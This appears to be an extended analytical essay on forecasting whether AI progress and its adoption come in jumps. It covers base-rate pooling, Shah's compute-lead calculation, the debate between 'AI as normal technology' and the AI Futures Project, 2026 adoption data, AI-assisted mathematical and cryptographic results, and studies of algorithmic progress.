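Here *w* is the weight on the field's own record, between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of observations in that record. Individual observations within a field have variance σ², and the true averages of different fields have variance τ². Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average.

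The formula weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. An average of *n* observations has variance σ²/*n*, so the field's own record has precision *n*/σ². True values vary between fields with variance τ², so the average of other fields has precision 1/τ² as an estimate for this field. Dividing the first precision by the sum of the two gives *w*. This version assumes that the average across other fields is known accurately.

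Suppose we want to estimate the average translation lag in a young field. Four of its discoveries have come into use, after an average of three years. The average in other fields is 15 years, and lags within a field have a standard deviation of six years, so σ² is 36. The result depends on how much fields differ from one another:

| | Fields resemble each other | Fields differ widely |
|---|---|---|
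| Standard deviation between fields (τ) | 2 years | 12 years |
| σ²/τ² | 36 ÷ 4 = 9 | 36 ÷ 144 = 0.25 |
| Weight on own record (*w*) | 4 ÷ 13 = 0.31 | 4 ÷ 4.25 = 0.94 |
| Estimated lag | 11.3 years | 3.7 years |

The four observations are the same in both columns. If fields resemble each other, four quick successes are probably mostly luck, and the estimate stays close to 15 years. If fields differ widely, the young field is probably faster than the others.

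When a field has no record of its own, *n* is zero and the estimate is 15 years in both columns. But the first forecaster would expect the true average to be roughly between 13 and 17 years, and the second between 3 and 27, a range so wide that the second forecast is almost useless for planning.

This also explains why pulling several estimates towards a common value reduces the total error on average, even when the quantities are unrelated. Charles Stein and Willard James proved this result in the 1950s and 1960s, and it once puzzled statisticians. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the example of a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. Gelman points out that unrelated quantities will probably differ enormously, so τ² will be large and the estimates will hardly move. Pooling is therefore fairly safe as long as the forecaster honestly estimates how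 much fields differ.

That estimate must come from comparing fields, and it can shrink once we account for known causes. For instance, the differences between industries in Mansfield's first survey were no longer statistically significant once he accounted for how heavily firms invested in research. A forecaster who knows how heavily the new field invests in research should use the rate predicted for that level of investment instead of the average of other fields.

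The formula still treats the new field as a member of the same family as the others. If AI differs from every earlier technology in a way that matters, the spread among earlier technologies will not reveal it, and the formula will give a wrong answer with too little uncertainty.

### Conditions a forecaster can check

These ideas lead to six conditions. They rarely hold perfectly, but a forecaster can check each one separately and estimate which way a failure would bias the result.

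1. *The outcome is the same.* Exchangeability applies to a particular outcome, so a forecaster should ask whether the same event would count as a success in both fields. A licence from a drug regulator has no equivalent for most software. To apply the medical rate to a program for reading X-rays, for instance, they must first decide whether a sale, a trial in one hospital or routine use in most hospitals is the equivalent of a licensed treatment.

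2. *The unit of counting is the same.* AI Impacts found that 1.4 percent of new data points were large robust jumps, but its average rate per trend was only 0.1 percent a year. Suppose an AI benchmark gets 20 new records a year. If each had an independent 1.4 percent chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 25 percent, or 250 times the yearly rate. Which unit is better depends on what causes jumps. If every serious attempt has some chance of a breakthrough, the rate per attempt should carry over. If jumps depend on rare outside events such as wars, the rate per year is more suitable. Frequent records are also likely to be smaller steps, which makes 25 percent too high.

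3. *Nobody selected the cases for their outcome.* AI Impacts' sample fails this condition, so its rate is probably too high for an ordinary trend. Selection can also affect the new field's own record. In a young field, the only discoveries with a known translation lag are those that people already use. The slow ones have not finished, so the average lag looks shorter than it is. A good test is whether someone could have written down the rule for choosing cases before knowing the results, as Sempere nearly did by taking technologies from an existing list.

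4. *The causes of delay or of jumps are similar.* This condition comes from Norton and from Pearl and Bareinboim. A forecaster should name the main causes of the old rate and look for each in the new field. The record speed across the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aircraft had to cross the whole ocean before any of their speed counted. That jump is informative about an AI task with a similar all-or-nothing requirement, and much less so about one where partial success is already useful.

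5. *The effort is similar.* A rate per year reflects how much research people did each year. If a field suddenly has ten times as many researchers, ten years' worth of attempts could fit into one, and a yearly rate from the past would be too low. But progress may not speed up tenfold. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an estimate that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. If so, a field must double its effort every 13 years just to keep progressing at the same speed. Counting attempts instead of years, as Yin and Wang did, removes part of the problem but does not adjust for harder questions.

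6. *The jump is of a size that matters in the new field.* A threshold that picks out dramatic events in a slow field may miss dangerous ones in a fast field.

The sixth condition causes the most trouble for AI.

### When ten years is too large a unit

AI Impacts recorded only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. In 2020, Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, estimated how far ahead a secret AI project could get by spending much more than its rivals. He imagined an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had run for five years and would finish the next day. He put its cost at about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest AI projects of the time.

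He then compared that ratio with the growth of computing power in OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, which found that the amount used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. If 10,000 times the money buys 10,000 times the computing power, the calculation is:

number of doublings = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3

lead = 13.3 × 3.4 months ≈ 45 months, or about 3.8 years

Shah's answer was slightly under four years. He concluded that such a project would not be a large robust jump by AI Impacts' standards, and probably not even a small one.

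The result depends on how fast the trend was already rising. If computing power grew fourfold a year, the slower rate that Shah and colleagues later cited, the same project would be about 6.6 years ahead. It would be at least ten years ahead only if computing power normally grew no more than about 2.5-fold a year. The lead also shrinks as ordinary projects become more expensive. If they cost $10 billion each, a trillion-dollar project would be 100 times as large and, at the 2018 rate, less than two years ahead.

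Shah used the estimate to argue that a sudden increase in spending is unlikely to make AI jump. The estimate also shows that the scale is badly matched to AI. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, which struggled to stay coherent over a few paragraphs. Four years later it released GPT-4, which could pass many professional exams. A company or government that secretly made that much progress in one step might have an enormous advantage, but AI Impacts' method would not record a jump.

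Rates of large jumps are even harder to apply to another field. If computing power grows fourfold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about a million and a hundred years is a factor of about 10⁶⁰, which no project could produce in one jump. But for the tallest structures, a century of progress once meant 11 centimetres. The finding that 32 percent of trends had a jump of at least a hundred years therefore combines events of very different importance, and is weak evidence about how often a fast-growing technology gets three years ahead of its trend.

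Every jump of more than ten years is also a jump of more than three, so the rate of ten-year jumps is a minimum for the rate of three-year jumps in the same set of trends. To learn how far above that minimum the true rate is, someone would have to recount the jumps in the original data with a lower threshold.

That threshold should depend on why the jump matters. If the concern is that safeguards will be out of date, a forecaster could estimate how long developers need to test and replace them, then count past cases in which a technology got further ahead than that. If the concern is that one country will dominate others, the size of the advantage may matter more than the number of years. The first atomic bombs had about two thousand times the explosive power of conventional explosives of the same weight, which would have mattered however fast the earlier trend was.

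Another option is to compare each jump with how much its own trend usually fluctuates. Farmer and Lafond did something similar when they adjusted their forecast errors for the past volatility of each technology's costs. This puts slow and fast technologies on a common scale, but it measures how surprising a jump is rather than how much harm it could do.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters have so many classes, units and thresholds to choose from that they can often find a base rate that supports what they already believe. One person can compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy, and another can compare it with the atomic bomb. People who follow these debates call this "reference class tennis", because each side keeps responding with a new class.

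Fisher and Severini describe a long-running dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil argues that each technology levels off but is replaced by a steeper successor, so technology as a whole grows exponentially. Modis replies that this growth is only the middle of an S-shaped curve and will slow down. Much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis's own research, so they disagree mainly about which type of curve history follows. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 percent, though he called the forecast notional rather than scientific. Use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

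Fisher and Severini conclude that disagreements over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how to interpret the history of technology, and that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle them. This goes too far if it means that all interpretations are equally good. Someone who compares AI with the atomic bomb is claiming that the two share causes, such as a hidden source of power or a minimum size, and others can check whether AI has them.

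In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good. Two years earlier, after studying research on successful forecasters, he had urged people to use the outside view far more. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or crowds, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

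Kokotajlo objected that people give these other methods credit that reference classes earned. Researchers have evidence that reference classes improve forecasts, but this doesn't justify trusting a feeling that something is too weird to happen. He proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using. He did not want them to give up reference classes, which he said he loved. But he adopted a stricter standard for them, under which forecasters should call a comparison with only a few loosely similar cases an analogy.

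Some readers thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One reviewer replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", but those words are still useful. The reviewer said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own judgements, and suggested pausing to say which kind of outside view one means. Kokotajlo called that suggestion very sensible but stood by his stronger proposal. Another reader kept both terms because they separate reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms, without implying that either is better.

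Kokotajlo's proposal to name the specific method is useful in arguments about AI, where "the outside view says a leap is unlikely" could refer to the rate of quick use, the rate of jumps, a smooth trend in test scores or plain disbelief. Once the method is named, readers can check the relevant conditions. But the choice of reference class is a bigger problem, and a forecaster who names the method correctly can still choose a convenient class.

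Defenders of base rates have a strong argument against dropping them for that reason. People who rely on intuition also choose which facts to emphasise, and nobody can see those choices. Kahneman's textbook team had a relevant record but ignored it, and underestimated the time they needed by years. A forecaster who states a class and a rate at least gives critics something to correct. Forecasters can make cheating harder by choosing the outcome, unit and class before looking up the rate, and by also reporting the rates from other reasonable classes. The choice of class hardly matters if those rates are close together, but rates that are far apart suggest that the fields differ widely and that none of the rates deserves much weight.

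This defence works best against unaided intuition. It is weaker against a forecast based on well-understood causes, such as the one an observer in the 1950s could have made from the speed a missile needs to cross the Atlantic. It is also weaker for a new kind of event than for textbooks, because the evidence for the outside view comes largely from situations with many similar cases.

Kokotajlo's post opens with an unnamed person's argument that, since nobody has seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities once it reaches a human level), any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count. The partial pooling formula partly supports both positions. With no takeoffs on record, *n* is zero, so a statistical estimate has to come entirely from other fields.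 But the estimate's uncertainty depends on how much fields differ, and without any takeoffs to observe, nobody can check whether AI takeoff belongs with the other fields.

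## Do the usual delays between discovery and use apply to AI?

A forecaster needs to know what causes the delay between discovery and use in medicine before applying it to AI. Different obstacles slow drugs, materials and AI training methods on their way from the laboratory to users.

### Six causes of delay

Before a discovery can be used, someone has to see what it is good for, as Florey and Chain did with penicillin about ten years after Fleming found it. Engineers have to build a version that works outside the laboratory, and a factory may have to mass-produce it. Regulators or customers may want proof that it is safe. Organisations often have to rearrange their work around it, and people have to decide to use it.

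| Cause of delay | New drug | New material | New AI training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a use | Can take years | Often quick | Quick if test scores rise |
| Building a practical version | Finding a safe, effective dose | Turning a sample into a usable part | Making it work in a full-sized model |
| Manufacture | New production line | Often the longest step | Almost none for the software, but it needs chips |
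| Safety testing and regulation | Years of human trials | Depends on the use | Mostly the developer's own tests |
| Reorganising work | Usually little | New equipment around it | None for the developer, often a lot for customers |
| Adoption | Doctors and insurers must accept it | Buyers must replace old equipment | Existing users get it in an update |

For a new drug, the hardest delay to avoid is testing in people. In the studies that Hanney and colleagues compared, the average time from the first human trial to the regulator's decision was about eight years. Even if AI found a perfect candidate overnight, those years would remain unless the trials changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that clinical trials limit the benefits of AI in medicine, but ask whether computer simulations and reformed regulators could make testing faster.

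The obstacle to using a new material is often manufacturing it. For example, engineers needed decades to learn how to make the superconductor YBCO into long tapes.

A new AI training method avoids most of these delays. Researchers can try it on a small model and see within days whether test scores improve. They then repeat the test on larger models, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. If it still works, the developer uses it in the next full training run, tests the finished model and replaces the old one on its servers. People who already use the product get the improvement without buying or installing anything.

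AI discoveries can come into use quickly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and by October 2019 Google was using a model based on it to interpret search queries. But this is a famous success picked with hindsight, and other AI methods have taken much longer. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes the transformer, spent decades out of favour, partly because researchers preferred other ideas and partly because they lacked suitable chips.

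The medical lag is a poor guide to how long a successful AI method takes to reach users, because the route is shorter in AI. But a short route does not show how many methods succeed. If 95 of every 100 new training methods failed in the first small test, at most five would reach users quickly, however short the route.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a better training method only begins a process with four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect large economic effects to take decades.

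Their best evidence comes from decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used a transformer.

One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its predictions partly relied on doctors having already spotted the problem.

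Learning from experience is also slow when gaining that experience is dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers could not safely test poor driving software on the road millions of times.

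Outside dangerous work, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the delay to habits and organisations. A company can release a product to everyone in a day, but people still need time to change how they work. An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would apply even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up", and they accept that sudden improvements in methods are possible. Their forecast is therefore about how often advances are quickly put to use, not how often sudden advances occur.

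### How electricity changed the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Builders put many floors around the engine, and according to the History News Network, the belts all ran at the same speed.

Owners who bought electric motors at first kept much of this arrangement. With group drive, one motor turned the shafts and belts for several machines. The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that group drive added equipment to factories without changing their layout. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and let owners redesign the building around the flow of work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to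 Wires*, found that electricity saved energy, but that its more important effect was to let factories produce more from the same labour and equipment.

American factories took about 40 years to get most of their mechanical power from electric motors. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than half a percent of that power. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and did not pass 50 percent until the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged in the same decade, and David found a strong association between the surge and unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

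He also showed mathematically that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. Suppose a new method makes goods 30 percent more cheaply, and *s* is the share of output that factories make with it. If the old cost is 1, then:

average cost = 1 − 0.3*s*

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which *s* grows at a speed proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). The percentage fall in average cost each year is then proportional to:

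*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − 0.3*s*)

Costs fall fastest when *s* is about 54 percent. At 11 percent, the share in 1904, they would fall only about a third as fast. We should therefore expect weak productivity figures early on, even from a technology that later transforms industry.

The 40-year delay in electrification is weaker evidence about organisational delay than it appears, because the technology was unfinished for about half that time. According to David, the main components of a universal electricity supply were not in place until around 1902 or 1903. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. A factory owner who waited in 1895 may therefore have had good reason to. Counting from 1903, it took closer to 20 years for most factory power to become electric.

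David drew the comparison in 1990 to argue that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, and he warned against using it to predict how they would spread. He wrote that their later course would depend on private and public decisions that nobody had yet made.

### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that they looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Software for predicting crime or sepsis needed a formal decision, a large contract and staff training, but a doctor can consult a language model without asking the hospital.

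The group supports this with surveys from 2024 and 2025. In one, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In another, 62 percent of programmers already used it to help write code. In a third, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but one reader of the post pointed out that this survey covered only doctors who already used language models.

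The AI Futures Project attributes the fast uptake of AI to its generality and its resemblance to a human helper. A lawyer can give it a request that would otherwise go to an assistant, so the law firm does not have to reorganize first. By contrast, the main benefits of the electric motor depended on a new factory layout.

These surveys measure how many people use AI, not how much of their work depends on it. Another reader of the post was still signing documents with a pen and faxing them about forty years after the people involved began using email. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a contract has adopted AI, but the court, the client and the other side's lawyer still work at the same speed as before.

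The AI Futures Project also replies that its forecast depends mainly on use by AI companies, governments and the military, not by the average firm. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, understand them better than anyone and can start using them at once. If those models speed up AI research, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories would not hold capability back, so the evidence about electric factories has little bearing on this part of the argument.

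### Use and effect in 2026

The surveys behind this debate are now old, but newer figures still show a gap between using AI and benefiting from it. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

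Each side can explain these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect many firms to use a new technology before they learn to profit from it. The AI Futures Project would point to the computing firms that are far ahead of the average. The Census figure counts firms rather than working hours, and a manager may not know that staff are using AI on their own. We also can't place AI on David's curve by comparing this 25 percent with the 11 percent for electric motors in 1904, because the first is a share of businesses and the second is a share of mechanical power.

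The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where AI has few physical obstacles. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI privately. The combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrank at each step towards a finished product:

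| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of them did not rise. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them.

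They explain the pattern by *weak links*, steps that still depend on people and therefore limit the whole process. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. If we give the two inputs equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to:

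output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and human effort both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling both the code and the capacity for human work, such as reviewing code, doubles output.

The equal weights are only for illustration. The study is also not a randomised experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Quartz (2026) notes that some of the gap may close with time, since code written now may appear in a product months later and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The effect on releases has also grown with each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, a third of the combined effect.

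### When the human steps disappear

The weak-link calculation helps show where the two camps disagree. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until developers build "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at virtually any task. Until then, people can move to the steps AI can't yet do, and those steps limit the whole process. Strong AGI could do those steps too, and both camps agree that it would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it within the next decade.

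They disagree about how AI would become that capable. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI companies to build such systems largely by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can become that capable only through long experience in the world, which would keep progress slow. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps through AI improving itself.

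This makes the normal-technology view a conditional forecast. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that AI belongs with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The objection is sound about the long term, because slow effects in 2026 show that people are still weak links but not how long they will remain so.

### Discoveries made by AI

Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. If mathematics and theoretical computer science count as science, AI results from 2026 have already proved them wrong, including several that settled questions open for decades. These results are also a small test of whether AI discoveries become useful faster than others.

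On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The company's AI, Claude, helped find it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, as Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

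Prime numbers are important in encryption, but engineers did not have to wait for the proof to use what it implies. In the 1970s, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalised hypothesis is true. Computers already use randomised tests with a negligible chance of error, and since 2002 mathematicians have had a reasonably fast test that is certain without the hypothesis. The proof makes Miller's test certain too, but it gives programmers little reason to change their software.

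The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October had a quicker effect, though mainly on theory. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this hypothesis or a stronger version, and have lost that support.

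An algorithm can run in less than exponential time and still be too slow to be useful. Suppose one needed 2 to the power of *n*/log₂*n* steps to solve a problem with *n* variables. With 1,000 variables, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Engineers already solve many far larger problems of this type every day, because real cases have patterns that software can exploit. A faster algorithm also does not automatically break encryption. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and people kept using codes based on factoring by choosing longer keys.

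The result on matrix multiplication looks more practical, because computers multiply matrices (grids of numbers) constantly, including when they train AI. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI's AI proved that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³. For *n* = 10,000, the difference is a factor of a thousand:

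10,000³ ÷ 10,000^2.25 = 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000

However, the exponent describes only how the work grows, not the constant that multiplies it. If the new method's constant is more than a thousand times as large as the school method's, the new method is slower even at this size. Programmers do not use the methods behind the previous record exponent of about 2.37 because their constants are so large that they would be faster only on impossibly large matrices. A version of the new method with a small enough constant would quickly become useful, since software could call it in place of the old one.

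HAWK's designers withdrew it in response to an attack published the day before, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that could withstand attacks by quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic described the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, on July 28 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). An AI model working with one researcher had found it in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

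The attack could have an effect so soon because nobody had to build anything with it. It gave a few people a reason to change a decision they could change at once. It also came before anyone had deployed HAWK. If millions of devices had used HAWK, their makers would have had to replace it in all of them. But because nobody was using it yet, the withdrawal only barely counts as practical impact. It changed which standard organisations might adopt, but not what they were already doing.

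These four results can't show how often AI-made discoveries are used quickly, because they are famous cases and the three theoretical ones were less than two months old by early December. Even a fast-moving field often needs longer than that to turn an idea into a product. The results do suggest that how soon a discovery is used depends less on whether an AI made it than on what it is for. Finding a flaw in a proposed standard is useful to an obvious group, whoever finds it, but few people have an obvious use for a proof that confirms what engineers already assumed.

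They also differ from the discoveries in the argument about AI leaps, which are advances in building AI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may never have a practical use, but people can work on other problems with the abilities that helped to find it.

### What limits capability and what limits its effects

Regulation, the need to reorganise work, and slow adoption by customers mainly delay AI's effects on society. A developer can improve a model without any hospital buying it or any factory changing its layout. Because these delays account for much of the time between a discovery and its wider effects, long delays between discovery and use in other fields are weak evidence against a jump in AI capability.

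Improvements in AI capability also face delays. Researchers have to recognise that a method is promising and make it work in large models. They also need enough chips and electricity, which take time to produce. Slow adoption can hold capability back indirectly, because developers need revenue or patient investors to pay for larger training runs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a more direct connection between use and capability, since AI may have to learn some tasks by doing them in the world. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours, and it sees no reason why AI couldn't learn from as little experience or less. The driving example shows that the task alone doesn't determine how much experience a learner needs, but it doesn't show when AI will need so little. The need for real-world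 experience probably also varies by task, since a computer can check a mathematical proof on its own, while finding out whether a new treatment works requires trying it on patients.

Some uses of AI also avoid the usual delays. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow adoption process. A criminal who uses AI to break into a computer doesn't need a regulator's approval or retrained staff. The need for materials, specialised equipment and practical skill would still slow a biological attack.

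## Has AI progress come in jumps so far?

Slow adoption doesn't show whether AI itself has improved smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence that it hadn't improved smoothly. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any earlier program, without learning from human games. Hanson replied that one big advance is weak evidence about how often big advances occur, just as one large earthquake should barely change our estimate of how common they are. Two big advances in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence.

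### Hanson's citation test

Papers that make larger advances tend to be cited more. If AI progress depended more on a few large advances than progress in other sciences does, a few AI papers should therefore receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson had not counted the citations, but he expected them to be distributed across recent machine-learning papers much as they are in other fields.

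He had some reason to. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared several disciplines with very different average numbers of citations. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline:

relative citations = citations of the paper ÷ average citations per paper in its field

Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average gives a paper with 50 citations in a field that averages ten the same score as a paper with ten in a field that averages two. After this adjustment, the distributions for all the disciplines studied fell on the same curve. However, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) checked this on a larger scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* and found that many fields had fairly similar distributions, but quite a few did not. We would therefore have to count citations to AI papers to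 know whether AI follows the common curve.

Even if citations in AI follow the same distribution as in other fields, that distribution could be very unequal. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. What counts as small is partly a matter of judgment. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed quantities, and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.1, the top 1 percent of papers receive 11 percent of citations and the top 10 percent receive 43 percent. If every field looked like this, AI would be no lumpier than the others, but a few papers would still matter a great deal.

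Fields could also have similar citation curves for reasons unrelated to the size of their advances. Researchers are more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited, which makes citations unequal in any field. Hanson also raised the possibility that citations depend on a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly or vastly better than the second best. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

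Citations also don't measure capability, so passing Hanson's test would show only that the field's publications are ordinary. One reader of his post pointed out that the first atomic bomb came from many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion alone. Someone counting citations might have seen steady progress while the explosive yield went from zero to 22 kilotons. Leading AI companies also now keep many of their methods secret, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4. This makes the test better suited to the AI research of 2018 than to that of 2026.

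### How much came from a few innovations

Another way to measure lumpiness is to work out how much each innovation improved AI systems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) does this for the efficiency of training language models. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold gain. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

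They first trained small models, replacing modern components with older ones to see how much more computing power the models needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Two larger changes accounted for most of the progress. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for their training data.

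Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale:

share of progress = log(gain from one change) ÷ log(total gain)

For the amount of computing power typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
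| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better training data and many small innovations could explain the difference. But even if small improvements explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for about 72 percent of the progress. This is evidence against Hanson's view that most of the value in AI research comes from many small innovations, at least for training efficiency.

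The evidence is far from conclusive. The largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from it to the far larger models of 2023. They may also have underrated the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. The period studied ends before the arrival of *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

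A large innovation does not always cause an equally large jump in performance. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power. In the experiments, it was about eightfold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold for the larger models of 2017. Developers therefore got much of the benefit gradually, as they bought more chips.

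The size of the transformer's jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the rate we compare it with. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023, so the transformer's 77-fold gain equals about six years of progress. But that rate includes the transformer's own contribution. The other changes together account for only about a 9.5-fold gain over the 11 years, or 1.23-fold a year, and at that pace a 77-fold gain would have taken about 21 years. The transformer could therefore count as a discontinuity of more than ten years in training efficiency by AI Impacts' standards, though probably not a robust one, because the trend before 2017 is poorly known.

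### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in two of AI's most famous successes and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. One of the two was chess, where Elo ratings are used to predict the results of games. The rating of the best program on a Swedish list rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years of progress.

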